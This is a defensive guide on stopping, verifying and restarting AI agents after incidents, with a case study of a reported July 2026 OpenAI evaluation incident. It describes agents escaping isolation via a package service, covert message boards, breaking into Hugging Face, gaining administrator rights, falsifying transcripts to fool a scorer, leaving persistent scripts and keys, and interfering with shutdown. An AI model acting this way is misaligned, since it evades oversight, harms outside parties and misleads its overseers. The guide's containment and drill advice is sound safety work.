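Responders need to decide which agents to stop within seconds, before they understand the incident. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 discussed how isolating one host may not be enough, because agents can use several tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The stop controller can use its launch records to make a first list of every run that shares a credential, a parent job or a writable service with the suspect run. If three agents out of 400 look suspicious but all 400 can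 write to the same package mirror, responders should freeze all 400 and later release those they can clear from the records.

### What 400 agents can do before a control takes effect

Suppose each of those 400 agents takes three actions a minute that affect outside systems, such as sending a message or changing a remote file. Together they take 1,200 a minute, or 20 a second. Suppose also that this rate stays constant and that each control ends all such actions once it takes effect. The table shows how many more actions the agents would take after the stop order if responders relied on each control alone.

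| Control | Time until effective | Further outside actions |
|---|---|---|
| Closing egress | 5 seconds | 100 |
| Refusing model requests | 35 seconds | 700 |
| Waiting for tokens to expire | 15 minutes | 18,000 |

The 35 seconds is the longest delay OpenAI gives for Control Room, and the other times are invented for the example. The total is 100 if responders close egress and refuse model requests at the same time, and 700 if they wait for the model gateway to finish before closing egress.

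The assumption that each control stops every action is optimistic. If one action in 20 comes from a script that no longer needs the model, those scripts still take one action a second after the gateway closes, and the total reaches 1,565 by the end of 15 minutes instead of 700. Closing egress can also miss indirect routes and jobs already running outside. Responders should therefore still order the slower controls, even if the fastest one seems to have worked.

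The example also leaves out the time before the order, which can matter far more. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* describes an incident in September 2026 in which OpenAI staff received a top-priority alert in less than 12 minutes and a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later, but the model continued for nearly two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. In that time, the example's 400 agents would take about 180,000 actions, whereas cutting the execution delay from 35 seconds to 5 would prevent 600.

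If there were as many agents as used the July message board, every figure in the table would triple. But the rate of three actions a minute may be high for some kinds of activity. Greenblatt reports that those agents together sent just over 70,000 messages and files in about a week, or roughly seven a minute, though they did other things too.

### Orders to send together and orders that must wait

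A single command to the stop controller should block launches, refuse model requests, close egress and revoke any credentials that only the agents use. These controls act in different places and don't depend on each other's results. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. Responders therefore shouldn't have to issue each order by hand.

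The controller should freeze the machines slightly later, so that the launch block can keep the scheduler from replacing them. It can wait for the control plane to acknowledge the block, but only for a second or two. After that it should freeze them anyway, because a few replacements without model or network access can do much less than the originals.

Operators who can't automate the sequence and have to send one order at a time should first stop whatever is causing harm fastest. They should cut egress if data is leaving, or apply the launch block if agents are creating more agents.

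Closing egress also blocks an agent's logs if its environment sends them over the same network as its other traffic. The operator can avoid this by sending logs through the host or an outside supervisor. Any exception to the egress rule should cover only the log store, and the agents should have no way to read from that store, or they could use it to exchange messages. If no separate path exists, responders should still close egress, because unsent logs will usually remain on the frozen machine.

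Responders also need credentials that keep working during the stop. If they sign in through the same identity system as the agents, an order to end every session will end theirs too. The usual remedy is a small set of emergency accounts that the operator stores separately and tests in drills. Without these accounts, responders may need several minutes to create new credentials for themselves before they cancel a shared one. Meanwhile, the closed network limits what an agent inside it can do with the shared credential.

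That protection doesn't apply if someone has already copied the credential to an outside machine. Responders should then cancel the credential immediately, even if they lose some of their own access. They can still freeze the virtual machines through the host and read the disks later.

### Credentials and the tokens derived from them

An agent can often use one credential to get others. For example, it may be able to use a stored key to get a session token that works for an hour, and that token may let it create a second key. If responders cancel only the token, the agent can use the original key to get a new token. If they cancel only the original key, the token and the second key may keep working.

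Responders should therefore begin with the parent, the original key, by stopping the issuer from accepting it. They then cancel the tokens it produced and delete any keys or accounts created with those tokens. Some identity systems can reject every token issued before a chosen time, so responders don't have to find each one. The cutoff should be the moment the issuer stopped accepting the original key, because using the time of the stop order would miss any token the agent obtained in between.

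Sometimes the operator can't cancel a credential. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, an identity security company, about an exposure of keys at OpenCode in October 2026. OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that keys for providers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been exposed. It said 1.4% of users were affected, and some reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the provider that issued a key can revoke it, and the account holder has to make the request. The account holder may not know about the leak, so containment includes notifying them promptly.

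BeyondTrust's article suggests measuring readiness by how quickly an organisation can identify every credential a given agent can use. An operator can time this in a drill. If identifying them takes an hour, step 5 will take at least an hour, however fast the revocation is.

### The guide from NIST, NSA and CISA

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on incidents of this kind. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence,"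 so the title doesn't limit the guide to machines that surpass people.

The guide groups ten practices into five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design technical controls and put them in place<br>2. Prepare the organisation and its staff to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity |
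| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information publicly |

The numbered practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are better read as a list of duties than as a timetable. Evidence is fifth and shutdown is sixth, which readers can easily mistake for an instruction to investigate first. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) joins the two with the word "then," which is not in the original list. The agencies tell organisations to apply the practices continuously throughout an incident. Their first practice also includes automated enforcement and ways to block, contain or terminate an agent rapidly, and responders could not terminate an agent rapidly if they had to finish analysing the evidence first.

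The two response practices contain most of the default sequence. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend automatically shutting down the affected runs and pausing similar agents. They also recommend revoking any credentials the agents had accessed, rebuilding compromised environments and closing routes by which an agent could return. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that an organisation's shutdown policies should cover control failures and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering. This resembles the fail-closed rule, because a broken monitor is a reason to act even if nobody has seen an agent misbehave.

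The agencies' definition of an incident is too narrow for a stop procedure. It covers only significant actions that nobody instructed an agent to take, and it counts a prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor as an instruction. A stop, like a boundary, has to work whatever the cause, although the distinction may be useful for statistics and for deciding how to retrain a model. According to the article that Lebanon24 summarises, responders can see an agent's identity, permissions and past actions long before they can establish its intent.

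An executive at Mitiga also criticizes the guide in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The guide names four layers to monitor: the model, the harness, the host and the network. It leaves out identity systems and access tokens, although a deployed agent acts through them and can't edit the records they keep. Mitiga sells incident response services, but the criticism matters in practice because responders can't cancel a derived token if nobody recorded its creation. An operator would therefore need to add records of token creation to follow the agencies' advice to revoke credentials after an incident.

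### Preserving evidence without delaying the stop

Investigators usually start by collecting the evidence likely to be lost soonest. The contents of memory can change within seconds, while logs may last for hours or weeks and a disk may stay unchanged until someone reuses it. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, stay fixed during an evaluation but change during training, so responders should save a copy before training continues.

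Logs are at risk of deletion from the moment of the incident. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026), Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue discusses cases where employees used AI tools without approval. Firewall records of outbound connections are likely to disappear first, and they are often the clearest evidence of what data left and when. Some companies searched for three days before finding that they didn't have the logs they had been asked for. Suspending deletion belongs in step 1 because it takes a few seconds, but it can't recover records the company never kept.

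A stop can also work correctly but leave no explanation. SC Media's *AI in network detection and response* describes a scenario in which a model's score triggers automatic isolation of part of a network. Six hours later, reviewers can't tell which traffic caused it, because the raw records have expired and nobody kept the score. Operators should store the evidence for each automatic stop with the stop order, because a team that can't explain one stop will have trouble deciding whether to trust the next.

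According to National Law Review, the agencies want organisations to keep model weights, environments, sandbox and network logs, and records of actions that controls blocked, as far as an investigation needs them. Blocked actions are easy to overlook because they did no damage, but they may be the only sign of what an agent was trying to do. ExecutiveGov reports that detailed records also matter because an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may not be able to reproduce an incident.

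Freezing removes most of the conflict between preserving evidence and stopping quickly, because responders can copy a frozen machine without hurrying. If each of the 400 agents has a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, the total is 6.4 terabytes. Copying that to storage at 2 gigabytes a second would take about 53 minutes, and copying the disks would take longer still.

If the machines had to keep running while responders copied them, and the other controls had failed, the agents could take about 64,000 more outside actions in those 53 minutes. Copying ten representative machines would take 80 seconds and allow 1,600. Responders should take only a sample, or skip the snapshot altogether, in the following situations:

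- They can't freeze the machines, and the agents are still able to cause serious harm.
- The agents may control the host. A compromised host may not freeze anything, and its copies would be unreliable, so cutting the power is safer.
- The only available storage is somewhere that other agents can read or write.
- Outside records already answer the important questions, and the memory contains secrets or personal data that the investigation doesn't need.

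A snapshot of an agent's memory may include live passwords and customers' files, so responders should encrypt it, limit who can open it and set a date for its deletion. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile such evidence with their privacy and retention rules before an incident, because a lawyer who first hears about the problem during a stop may delay the stop.

SC Media argues that some automatic responses need more justification than a model's score, however confident the model is. For an agent, a monitor's score can justify a freeze, but termination, which deletes the machines and their memory, should normally wait for independent evidence, such as a network record or a used decoy credential, unless delay would put people or outside systems at risk.

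### Actions that a stop interrupts

An incident stop will often interrupt an agent in the middle of a task, because agents work in many small steps. BeyondTrust's research, which Lebanon24 also reports, recorded about 1.28 million commands from coding agents over four weeks, in response to roughly 132,000 requests, or nearly ten commands per request.

Engineers have long faced a similar problem with machinery, because cutting power to a moving part doesn't always bring it to a safe position. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The standard doesn't cover AI agents, so the last column of the table is an analogy.

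| Category | On a machine | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remove power from the moving parts immediately | Freeze the agent and cut its access immediately, whatever is unfinished |
| 1 | Bring the parts to rest under control, then remove power | Let a trusted system finish or reverse actions already begun, then cut the remaining access |
| 2 | Bring the parts to rest under control and leave the power on | Pause the agent at a convenient point and leave its access in place |

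Under the standard, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. The same rule suits agents. A pause that leaves credentials and network connections working is convenient for maintenance, but the agent, or anyone who had hijacked it, could continue as soon as the pause ended.

The analogy is weak for category 1 because an agent under investigation can't be trusted the way a machine's motor controller can. If responders asked the agent to clean up its own work, it could use the extra time to send more data or hide what it had done. The payment service, the database or a proxy outside the evaluated system should therefore finish or reverse the agent's actions. Responders can give the agent a category 0 stop while these systems bring its unfinished actions to a safe state.

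A controlled stop should cover only actions that began before the order. Suppose the 400 agents together start 20 actions a second, and each action takes two seconds. About 40 actions are then in progress at any moment, and the trusted systems would have to finish or reverse only those. Letting the agents carry on as usual for ten seconds to reach a convenient point would allow 200 new actions.

An immediate stop can leave responders unsure whether a payment went through. For example, an agent sends an instruction to pay a supplier $8,000, and responders close the connection before the reply arrives. The payment service may have made the transfer, rejected it or never received the instruction. If someone later restarts the job and it repeats the instruction, the supplier may receive $16,000. The usual protection is to give each payment a unique number, so that the service detects a repeated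 instruction and doesn't pay twice. Responders can also use this number to check the payment's status, provided they have working credentials for the service.

A proxy that sends requests on the agent's behalf can reduce the uncertainty. It can refuse new requests while waiting a few seconds for replies to those already sent, and record any that arrive. The agent can stay frozen during this wait. The proxy needs a firm time limit so that a stuck reply doesn't keep a route open.

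If a transfer between two accounts is a single database transaction, the database either records both halves or undoes them when the connection breaks. But freezing the agent may leave the connection open, and the unfinished transaction can then keep records locked and make other programs wait for them. Responders should tell the database to end the agent's sessions, which normally makes it undo the unfinished changes and release the locks.

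That protection doesn't extend to a task of many separate changes. If an agent has updated 3,700 of 10,000 customer records and saved each one as it went, stopping it leaves some records updated and others not. The operator needs a record of the last completed change, and may have to choose between finishing the job with other software and restoring the old data.

Category 1 makes sense if interrupting an action would be more dangerous than completing it and a trusted system can confirm that the action was legitimate. For example, halting a firmware update halfway could leave a hospital device unusable. If responders don't know whether the action was legitimate, category 0 is the better default, because letting the action finish could complete a fraudulent payment.

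Operators can make the choice easier when they design the task. In guidance reported by CyberScoop, government agencies recommend that organisations adopting agents put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. One way is to hold each payment or deletion in an outside queue for 60 seconds before it takes effect. If the stop controller can cancel everything in the queue, the 700 actions that the agents take in the 35 seconds after a stop order would never take effect. This delays every legitimate action by a minute, which would be trivial for a supplier's invoice but unacceptable for an agent that routes emergency calls.

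### Removing residue and notifying affected parties

A terminated agent can leave behind an account that still works, a scheduled job that restarts it or instructions for another agent. Responders should block access to each shared service the agents could write to, then copy its contents, and only then delete anything. If they deleted the contents while other agents still had access, those agents might notice and post the instructions somewhere else.

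NIST, NSA and CISA recommend mapping the ways an agent could persist before any incident, with particular attention to copies of model weights and unmonitored access to a model. They also recommend discarding infrastructure after a single task. If every run starts with a new machine and disk, responders can delete the old ones and search only shared services, accounts and outside systems for anything the agent left behind.

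Responders usually have no right to alter someone else's systems. If an agent created an account at another company or published a malicious package, the owner of that system has to remove it. The operator therefore has to notify the owner before step 8 can be complete. The owner's records may also be about to expire, as Wityak's experience with firewall logs suggests.

Disclosures in 2026 were often much slower than this. The Mitiga executive writes in TechRadar that four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions between July and October, and that about half reached an outside party. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm one from May. Slow detection may explain some of these delays, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. After detection, a company has little reason to hold back a short warning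 until the investigation ends.

The first notice can be brief. It should give the period of the activity, the accounts and network addresses the agents used, what they appear to have done, and which logs the recipient should save. The operator should mark anything uncertain and correct it later. If the agents may be able to read the company's email, a phone call is safer. The operator can wait to publish details until the owners of vulnerable systems have had a chance to fix them.

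According to National Law Review, the agencies want notices to reach everyone whose systems the agents compromised, including organisations they only passed through to reach another target. Companies should also give the recipients' responders timelines and transcripts, and make any legally required reports to the authorities before voluntary ones to NIST and NSA. The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would set a 72-hour deadline for the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. That deadline may be reasonable for an official report, but an organisation needs to know within minutes if its passwords are in use on someone else's machine.

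## Verifying that activity has stopped and deciding to restart

An incident stop can appear to succeed while part of the agent's work continues. For example, a control may end every process on one machine but miss a scheduled job on another. Responders therefore need evidence from outside the evaluated system that nothing can still act. Someone then has to decide whether agents may run again.

### Accepted, terminated and unable to act

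The first response to a stop order is usually an acknowledgement, which shows only that some system accepted the order. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military operator who suspends a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The main interface confirms the order, but another agent that the system had delegated work to keeps issuing changes through a separate service.

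A terminated process is better evidence, but it shows only that that process has stopped. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that sub-agents can keep running unnoticed after an operator terminates the agent that launched them. Simple scripts can also keep running after an agent stops. Greenblatt found that in July 2026 some OpenAI agents left scripts that sent messages to the unsanctioned board after the agents' runs had ended.

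Responders need the evaluated system to be unable to act, which means that nothing the agent started, delegated or left behind can still have an effect. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which the usual signs of success appear before this condition is met. An agent puts a job in a queue and reserves a resource with an outside provider. The operator then receives confirmation of a successful cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. All three observations are accurate, but another program can still take the job from the queue and carry it out.

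Zhu and Wang simulated this kind of delayed action without real providers. The action still took effect in two runs that only cancelled the task, and in one that only withdrew the authority behind it. It failed in two runs where the receiving service also refused anything that relied on the old authority. Responders should therefore block pending work at the service that would carry it out, as well as at the agent that requested it.

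The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice in August. According to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, the centre said emergency controls may also need to restrict network access and cut the agent's link to its model.

Stopping an agent can start new activity. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a program that starts a task when the agent's regular signal stops. Lu would disable such a trigger before stopping the agent, which is sensible if the launch records list it. But responders shouldn't delay an urgent stop to search for triggers that may not exist. They can freeze all the agents' machines at the same time, so that a trigger on one of them can't fire, and then watch other systems for anything that starts in the next few minutes.

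### What to observe from outside

The table pairs parts of the default stop sequence with observations that don't depend on the agent's machine. No single source contains this list.

| Part of the stop | Outside observation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model requests | The inference gateway has served no requests from the stopped runs | Scripts that don't need a model, and agents that use another job's identity or a model elsewhere |
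| Egress | Network equipment outside the hosts records no flows from the agents' environments | Computation and messages behind the boundary, and jobs already running outside it |
| Credentials | A tester presents every known old credential, and each service refuses it | Credentials nobody listed, tokens derived from them, and sessions already open |
| Launches and termination | The scheduler's inventory contains no unexplained workloads and matches the hypervisors' own lists | Workloads on machines that neither list covers |
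| Residue | Storage records show no new writes to shared services | Old files waiting for a reader, and services nobody knew the agents could reach |

Unrelated work may continue, so the inventory doesn't have to be empty, but each remaining workload needs a known owner and a current reason to run. If an agent gained control of the scheduler, the scheduler's inventory is part of the evaluated system and could be false, so responders should compare it with a list from the hypervisors or the cloud provider's billing records. An inventory can also be incomplete even if nobody has tampered with it. OpenAI reported that all workloads from the affected model family had been shut down by 23 July, then found another low-traffic checkpoint (a saved version of a model) on 29 July.

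A quiet log may mean that the agent has stopped or that the logging has failed. A harmless test event on each route shows whether the observer still works, as in the boundary check before launch. The observer should also record refused attempts, because refused connections may be the only outside sign that an agent is still running behind a closed network boundary.

Separate checks can all pass while work is still moving between the systems they cover. Suppose service A reports at 10:00:00 that it has nothing left to send, then creates a message and sends it at 10:00:01. Service B reports at 10:00:02 that it has received nothing, and the message arrives at 10:00:03. Both reports were true when made, but there is still work to process. Zhu and Wang prevent this mistake by first barring new work under the old authority and then matching every message sent with one received. If A has sent 512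 messages and B has accounted for only 511, responders can't yet declare the system inactive.

The method gives one of three verdicts: stopped, still active or indeterminate. A display that showed only the first two would force responders to guess when the verdict is indeterminate. A timeout never counts as a successful stop. If an outside provider can't confirm that it cancelled a task, the verdict stays indeterminate no matter how long responders wait.

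The verifier can be less capable than the agent. Lu observes that checking a specific safety condition can be easier than solving the agent's task, so a simple program can check whether a process is running without understanding what the agent was trying to do. The verifier needs its own access to the evidence, and the agent must not be able to change the criteria. When a stop is urgent, responders should stop the agent before verifying, rather than leave it running while they prepare to prove that they can stop it.

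### Why an agent's own records are weak evidence

A transcript records an agent's reasoning, its commands and the results it received. It's often the most detailed account of an incident, but an agent may be able to falsify parts of it.

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, and two METR staff members examined about 1,300 transcripts from the July incident. In at least 96 of them, or roughly 7%, the agent falsified the record of one or more actions. In some cases, the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. The agents falsified records to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide their actions from people.

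All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Their search missed several known cases, so the true share is probably somewhat higher, and successful large-scale tampering might leave no trace in a transcript. They consider such tampering unlikely, because they would expect to have also seen cases between the crude tests and a perfect deception. Many agents had tried to change earlier entries in their real transcripts, but the investigators found none that had succeeded.

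OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This seems to conflict with the investigators' finding that false results appeared in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI's monitors may use different records, or OpenAI may mean that agents never altered stored entries. The published accounts don't show which explanation is right, and OpenAI's statement doesn't cover attempts OpenAI didn't observe.

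Protecting a log from later changes doesn't make its contents true. Suppose an agent's machine reports that it is idle while it sends a file, and an outside log permanently stores that false report. A network recorder outside the machine would still show the transfer, because it measures the traffic itself. Responders therefore need to know where each entry came from as well as who could have edited it.

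OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster that ran the service. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had materially changed the board's contents but can't rule it out. Records can also be incomplete without tampering. The investigators estimate that container resets removed 3–4% of the agents' activity from the transcripts after the agents had found the board.

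After a stop, transcripts can reveal an account or helper process that responders didn't know about, so they can check for it from outside. If a transcript ends with the agent reporting that it has deleted everything, responders still need to check whether it has.

### How long to watch for surviving activity

A surviving script may act only occasionally, so a single check can fall between two actions. Responders can estimate how long to watch if they assume that the script acts at random at a constant average rate *r*. The probability that it stays silent for a time *t* is then

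*e*^(−*rt*)

For 95% confidence, this probability has to fall to 0.05:

*t* = ln(20) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

For 95% confidence that a script has stopped, an observer needs to see about three hours without activity if the script acts once an hour on average, or three days if it acts once a day. For 99% confidence, the wait rises to about 4.6 / *r*, where *r* is the script's average rate of action, which is about 4.6 days for the daily script. If the observer notices only half of the script's actions, the visible rate halves and each wait doubles.

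The 95% means that if such a script had survived, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no activity for that long. It is not the probability that nothing survived, which also depends on how likely survival seemed beforehand. If responders thought there was a 50% chance that a daily script had survived, three days without activity reduce it to about 5%. If they thought the chance was 90%, it falls only to 31%, so they need to watch longer after a poorly executed stop than after a clean one.

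Responders rarely know *r*, so they must choose the slowest rate of activity they're willing to wait for. The agents in the earlier example took three outside actions a minute. At that rate, one minute of silence is enough to check for a single survivor. A three-day watch would reliably catch that agent but would have about a 90% chance of missing something that acts once a month.

The formula doesn't apply to a job on a fixed schedule. If a job runs at midnight every day, watching through one midnight is enough, as long as the observer would notice the run. A job set for the first of next month won't show any activity until then, so responders are more likely to find it by reading the schedule than by watching.

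The method fails completely for dormant residue, because its rate is effectively zero until someone or something activates it. In July, agents left key material on OpenAI's package service. Agents in a separate run found it on 19 July and used it to regain administrator access. The agents had stolen the key six days earlier, so a three-day watch for its use could have ended without an alarm. Agents also obtained some access tokens that lasted a year, longer than any operator could reasonably wait. Responders have to find and cancel such tokens or rebuild the service that accepts them.

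An agent may also go quiet while it is still running. After Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, some of them took the refusals for a temporary fault and decided to wait. An observer who counted only requests might have concluded that these agents had stopped. Early on 12 July, many agents on the message board stopped at almost the same moment, and the investigators don't know why. Another group of agents later rediscovered the board. Responders shouldn't treat an unexplained silence like that as proof that a stop worked, because whatever caused it might not have reached every agent.

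The watch is most useful for places that responders can't freeze, such as a shared service that other people still need. It can run while responders search for residue and rebuild machines, so it may not delay the restart. If they see any unexplained action, they should find and remove its source, then begin the watch again.

### Stand-down drills

A stand-down drill tests whether an operator can stop agents while they are working and prove that they have stopped. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends running the drill with agents that work as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together. The article also recommends giving agents no access to systems until the organisation is sure they will obey an order to stop. An external stop can't depend on obedience, so a drill needs to test the controls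 as well as the agents.

Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, proposes giving a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make and withdrawing its permission halfway through. The sequence below extends this test to a group of agents and adds hidden activity that continues after the stop, to test the verifier.

1. The drill team gives the agents simulated work that includes a delegated task, a queued account update and a notice waiting to go to a supplier. It also plants a harmless script on another machine without telling the responders.
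2. An authorised person orders a stop while the work is in progress.
3. The responders stop the group and record when each control takes effect.
4. A verifier who took no part in the stop checks for queued actions, working credentials, delegated tasks and missing logs.
5. The drill team reveals the hidden script. The drill fails if the verifier missed it or if any simulated action took effect after the deadline.

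A run of successful drills puts a limit on how often the stop is likely to fail. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of 59 independent successes in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 59 straight successes is therefore about 5%. A bound of 1% requires 299 straight successes. If one drill fails, the operator needs 93 drills in total to reach the 5% bound, assuming nobody changed the system after the failure. After a repair, the operator is testing a new system and should start the count again.

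These numbers count whole drills. All the agents in one drill depend on the same controller and staff, so stopping 400 agents together in each of 59 drills doesn't produce 23,600 independent results. Successfully stopping a single agent in each of 59 drills would be weak evidence that a group can be stopped. If each agent independently had even a 1% chance of surviving, at least one would survive in about 98% of attempts to stop 400.

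The bound applies only to conditions like those in the drills. Suppose 50 of the 59 drills took place during office hours and nine at night. All nine night drills succeeded, but on their own they give an upper bound of about 28% on the failure rate at night. At one drill a week, completing all 59 would also take more than a year, and the operator would probably have changed the model by then.

A real incident may differ from every drill. Lu warns that a capable agent may recognise a test and change its behavior or hide what it can do. Agents in a drill usually have harmless tasks and little reason to resist, while those in a real incident may already have administrator rights or know where the stop controls are. Staff may also be expecting the drill and have the right people awake and a current list of credentials ready.

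Other agents may interfere with a shutdown. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes a September study by Knecht, Schaller, Summerfield and Hagendorff that tested for this across 17 models and found interference in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. The experiments took place in controlled environments and don't show that agents could defeat a real external stop. They do suggest that some drills should leave other agents running with access to the target, to test whether they interfere.

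Operators can make drills more realistic by holding some without notice, replaying the conditions of past incidents and letting a red team take over the cluster first. But success against today's agents, however often repeated, doesn't bound the chance that shutdown will fail against a future system designed to evade it. An outside evaluator can at least prevent the operator from choosing only easy drills. An executive order issued by California's governor on 18 September says that independent parties should verify the effectiveness of emergency shutdown mechanisms on an ongoing basis.

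### Releasing the stop without restarting the agents

Under IEC 60204-1, the machine-safety standard that defines the three stop categories, resetting an emergency stop must not itself restart the machine. The reset only permits a restart, and someone must then give a separate start command. Otherwise, a worker who released the stop button could start the machine while a colleague's hand was still inside.

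An agent runtime can easily break this rule because its scheduler stores unfinished work. Suppose responders block new launches while 400 stopped jobs are still waiting to retry. If lifting the block makes the scheduler start all 400 within seconds, the reset has also restarted the work. Responders should cancel the waiting jobs before they lift the block, and each new run should need its own launch permit, job ID and credentials.

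The operator should restore the controls in an order that prevents any agent from running before the systems that monitor and limit it are ready. The operator can first restore monitoring and confirm that the boundaries are closed, then issue new credentials and reopen the model gateway, and allow launches last.

If leases expired only because the stop controller lost power, and an outside record confirms this, on-call staff can resume the frozen runs without a full investigation. They should still give a start command, because an attacker could cause an outage, and automatic recovery would resume the attacker's agents with all the others.

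### Conditions for running again

An operator should restart agents after an incident only when it understands the cause, has removed anything the incident left behind, and has retested the containment boundaries. Someone outside the affected project should also have to approve the restart.

The explanation of the cause has to cover the agent's behavior as well as any software flaw. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July with a rebuilt package service, but the research model had already learned in training to use improvised channels. Its agents set up a new message board the next day. A complete explanation may be impossible, but the operator can still act if it protects against every plausible cause. For example, if the evidence fits either a stolen credential or a flaw in a shared service, the operator can replace all the credentials and remove the service.

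The operator should build new machines from trusted files, because restoring the stopped ones could bring back something the agents left. A backup made before the alert may also contain something they left. In AISI's hacking evaluation, unsanctioned activity began three days before anyone detected it. Lu calls for a review of any saved state that the new run will reuse, including shared memory and stored instructions. OpenAI reinstalled the worker machines it knew agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, because it couldn't assume that it had found every foothold.

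The operator then has to repeat the two-sided boundary check, because repairs can open new routes. It should include the route the agents used and similar ones. The operator should also run at least one stand-down drill in the rebuilt environment, because earlier successful drills don't show that a stop controller still works after its permissions or network connections have changed.

The person who approves the restart shouldn't lead the delayed experiment or depend on its results. That person needs the evidence for each condition, including any indeterminate findings, and the authority to refuse. OpenAI now decides workload by workload whether to re-enable models, and it did not automatically clear lower-risk hacking evaluations after the incident.

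A small trial restart limits the damage if the operator is wrong to restart, but it would probably miss a rare problem. The operator should begin with short leases and few permissions, then lengthen the leases and add permissions only after the boundaries have passed their own tests.

Strict restart conditions can delay work that had nothing to do with the incident. The operator can apply them separately to each workload, based on the services, credentials and saved files it shares with the stopped runs. A document-sorting job that shares none of these may not need to stop. If two projects use the same worker program and one loses its authority, Zhu and Wang would let the program continue under the other project's authority, but only after recording the change and excluding anything that depends on the lost authority. If an outside provider still can't confirm that it cancelled a task for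 the project that lost its authority, the operator can keep that task's access blocked and restart work that doesn't use the provider.

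## How boundaries and stopping worked in the July 2026 OpenAI incident

OpenAI interrupted its hacking evaluations twice in July 2026. On 5 July it took a compromised package service offline, but the evaluations resumed two days later. It began stopping them again on 19 July. By then, agents had broken into Hugging Face and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's clusters.

The published accounts differ on some dates. OpenAI's technical report, which has the most precise times, puts the rebuilt package service online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI's August summary lists the rebuild under 8 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on an OpenAI conference talk, lists the repairs under 4 July, the day of the outage. On the technical report's dates, the rebuilt service ran for almost two days before agents got through it, while the summary's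 dates make the two events look nearly simultaneous.

### The intended boundaries

When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, it called the test environment "highly isolated", with network access only for installing packages. Each run had its own container inside a virtual machine, and separate network controls blocked direct connections to the internet. Packages came from OpenAI's internal mirror, the shared package service.

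The network controls stopped at least one direct attempt to reach the internet. On 9 July, an agent gained full privileges in the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect. The controls blocked the connection, and the agent went through the package service instead.

The runs could reach the service, and the service could reach the internet. At first, agents only used the service to leave one another notes. Later they exploited previously unknown flaws to make it relay their requests to the internet, and eventually to take control of the service itself. The containers and virtual machines couldn't prevent this because they allowed traffic to the service by design.

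Under the nesting rule, a service that agents can change can't be part of the boundary that contains them. It needs its own boundary further out. OpenAI's network controls enclosed the runs but left the service a network path to the outside.

### The missed chances to stop

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message on the package service | No response reported |
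| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | Around this date, an internal team saw message-board use and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights over the service | No response reported |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | Investigated an alert and advised that the run need not stop |
| 29 June | Ran their own commands on the service | No response reported |
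| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found the compromise and took the service offline |
| 6–7 July | No successful internet access reported | Started a rebuilt service, then resumed evaluations |
| 8 July | Regained internet access at 00:06 and started a new message board at 16:01 | No response reported |
| 11 July | Extracted Hugging Face secrets at 04:38 and ran commands on its servers at 16:07 | No response reported |
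| 13 July | Lost access when Hugging Face cut them off | No response reported |
| 17 July | Continued working against OpenAI's own systems | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |

In late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, the team saw communication between isolated runs and a route to the internet, both of which later made the attack possible. On 27 June, responders also recognised that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way through the network. Yet OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage and decided whether to restart did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the communication.

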